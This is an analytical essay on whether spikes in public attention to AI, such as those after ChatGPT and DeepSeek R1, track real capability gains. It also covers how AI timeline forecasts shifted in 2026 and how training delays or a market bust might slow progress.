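Attention to AI often jumps when a company releases something, but the size of the jump depends on more than what the model can do. Attention jumped when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about eight months after Epoch's date of March 2022 for GPT-3.5, the model on which it was based. Kucharavy, Schillaci and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense*, attribute the public's discovery of these models largely to training them for conversation, which let people without technical expertise use them.

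The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, and R1 was news around the world. Yet R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch's index, 3 points below the o1 model that OpenAI had released a month earlier. People were surprised that a Chinese company had come so close at what seemed a low cost, and that it had let anyone download the model. A researcher who used the surge of attention to judge how far the best models had advanced would have overestimated their progress.

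Kucharavy and colleagues also looked for a connection between searches and technical progress in language models, using Google Trends data on nine terms, including "large language model" and "fine-tuning". Searches for "self-attention", the central technique in these models, rose about a year after the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The researchers describe search volume as "a trailing indicator" of interest in a technology. They think it can help forecast how widely people will adopt a technology, but does not necessarily predict how fast the technology improves, because small groups of specialists determine that.

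Their evidence is weaker than their claim. They compared dates on a chart and ran no Granger test, and some terms, such as "attention" and "transformer", were ambiguous. But the reasoning seems right, and we would expect the lag because few people can search for a technique before somebody publishes it.

Kucharavy and colleagues then tried scientific citations, which should show what specialists are doing. Citations for "fine-tuning" and "transfer learning" matched what experts remembered. Citations for "attention" and "neural language model" tended to move in the opposite direction to the technology, perhaps because scientists had adopted more specific names, and those for "transformer" showed no connection. Databases also add papers late, which makes every recent topic appear to be declining. They concluded that forecasting the technology would require new methods.

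A researcher could test this directly with the thirteen record-setting reasoning models, by comparing searches for AI in the weeks before and after each release and checking whether the rise depends on the number of points gained. If searches rise just as much for a 0.3-point gain as for a 6-point gain, they mostly measure publicity. If they start to rise before releases, the researcher would also have to rule out leaks and advertising.

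### What moves the forecasters

Surveys show large shifts in experts' timelines, but it is hard to tell why. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the autumn 2023 survey. Both ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, so attention and capabilities rose together. The second survey took place just after the summer dip in ChatGPT's traffic, but the dip evidently did not cancel the effect of the releases.

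Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, offer a somewhat better comparison because people can update them at any time. The median date for the first general AI system moved up by roughly a decade in the spring of 2022, after Google and other companies published strong research results from models that most of the public had not yet heard of. It moved up again after ChatGPT and GPT-4. The forecasters seem to have responded to technical results even without wide publicity, though people who forecast AI for fun also read more about it than most.

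The AI Futures Project, a group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, explains each change to its forecasts. In 2026 it moved them earlier three times.

| Update | Change | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 | A faster trend in METR's time horizons, and new models |
| August | Slightly earlier | New methods based on AI's effect on programmers' speed and on AI revenue |
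| November | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines full coding automation as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Before the update, Kokotajlo thought this would require a model with a time horizon of three years of human work, or about 6,000 hours, and that horizons doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo then lowered the requirement to one year, or about 2,000 hours, and the doubling time to four months. By a rough calculation, reaching the required horizon from 12 hours would take about nine doublings, or 49 months, with the old numbers and 7.4 doublings, or about 30 months, with the new ones. Counting from February 2026, that moves the date from early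 2030 to mid-2028. These dates are close to the actual forecasts, although the group's model is more complicated.

Measurements account for only part of the change. The faster doubling came mainly from METR's data, but the lower requirement reflected how impressed Kokotajlo was by Claude Opus 4.6.

The November update was much larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Until then, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had thought a superhuman AI researcher only 50 per cent likely before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. The group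 also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The group published this on 10 November 2026, during that autumn's slide in AI shares. Its forecasts were moving in the opposite direction to market sentiment. This is one case, but it suggests that these forecasters do not simply follow the headlines.

News coverage of AI timelines sometimes follows the forecasts themselves. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had pushed back the date of AI's possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project said in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that this and other articles contained substantial errors. Anyone who used such coverage to measure the mood about AI would have counted the group's own forecasts a second time, with mistakes. Less than three months later, the group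 moved its dates earlier.

The forecasters also check their predictions against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the speed their scenario had predicted, and raised the figure to about 75 per cent in July. The scenario was too fast for 2025, but the group's model was too slow for late 2026. Before November, the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration that the group inferred from METR's report.

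Timelines can also change without any change in expected test results. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on tests in 2025. But Epoch points out that someone could expect rapid gains and still have a long timeline if they think tests are a poor guide to real work. Record scores and articles about stalled scores would both be weak evidence about timelines to such a person.

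In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer the method based on programmers' speed, but use a new method based on revenue as an alternative. The revenue method could make forecasts more sensitive to a bust. If customers cut their budgets in a recession, AI revenue could stall while the models kept improving, and a forecast based on revenue would wrongly move later.

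### From a bust to slower progress

A loss of enthusiasm could slow AI indirectly. If it caused a crash, companies might cut spending and get fewer chips, leaving them less computing power to train models and run experiments. Nobody appears to have published an estimate covering all these steps, but several forecasters have estimated the effect of deliberate delays.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

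| Delay | Estimated effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks before one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superhuman AI researcher 2 weeks later, automation of nearly all white-collar work 4 weeks later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence 37 days later | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Superhuman AI researcher 2 months later, automation of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later | Lifland |
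| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence 126 days later | Gould and Bostock |

The estimates come from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). They are similar partly because both rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent. Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

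The six-week delay has little effect in the model because Anthropic's staff can still run experiments, improve existing models and prepare for the next run. They lose only about one day of progress for every two weeks of delay. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and limits how much AI can help with research. Even so, researchers can keep using the previous model, which Gould and Bostock note is only slightly worse.

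Unlike either kind of delay, a bust would reduce the computing power available for experiments as well as for large training runs, and it could last for years. Suppose a company's stock of chips is due to double each year, from 100 units at the end of 2026 to 200 at the end of 2027 and 400 at the end of 2028. Contracts protect the 2027 deliveries, but a crash halves those for 2028. The company ends 2028 with 300 units, which it would otherwise have reached at the beginning of August, so it is five months behind.

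The delay to capabilities would probably be shorter. If half of all progress came from more chips and half from better methods, and methods kept improving on schedule, the delay would be about two and a half months. But researchers also need chips to test new methods, which would lengthen the delay. A bust that drove away customers could shorten it, because companies could use the chips that now serve those customers for research. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect slower growth in computing power and staff to slow progress, before allowing for AI's own contribution to research.

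Much would also depend on which companies ran out of money. A company that has to borrow to buy chips might stop training large models and sell its data centres cheaply to one with plenty of cash. The best model could then improve almost on schedule even as total spending on AI fell sharply. Epoch's index would reflect that improvement because it records the best score, whichever company achieves it.

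This route matters more the longer AI progress takes. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, a crash now would mostly affect chips delivered after that. If one doesn't arrive until the mid-2030s, several years of weak investment could delay it by a year or more, and signs of a crash in credit markets and company accounts would be worth including in a forecast.
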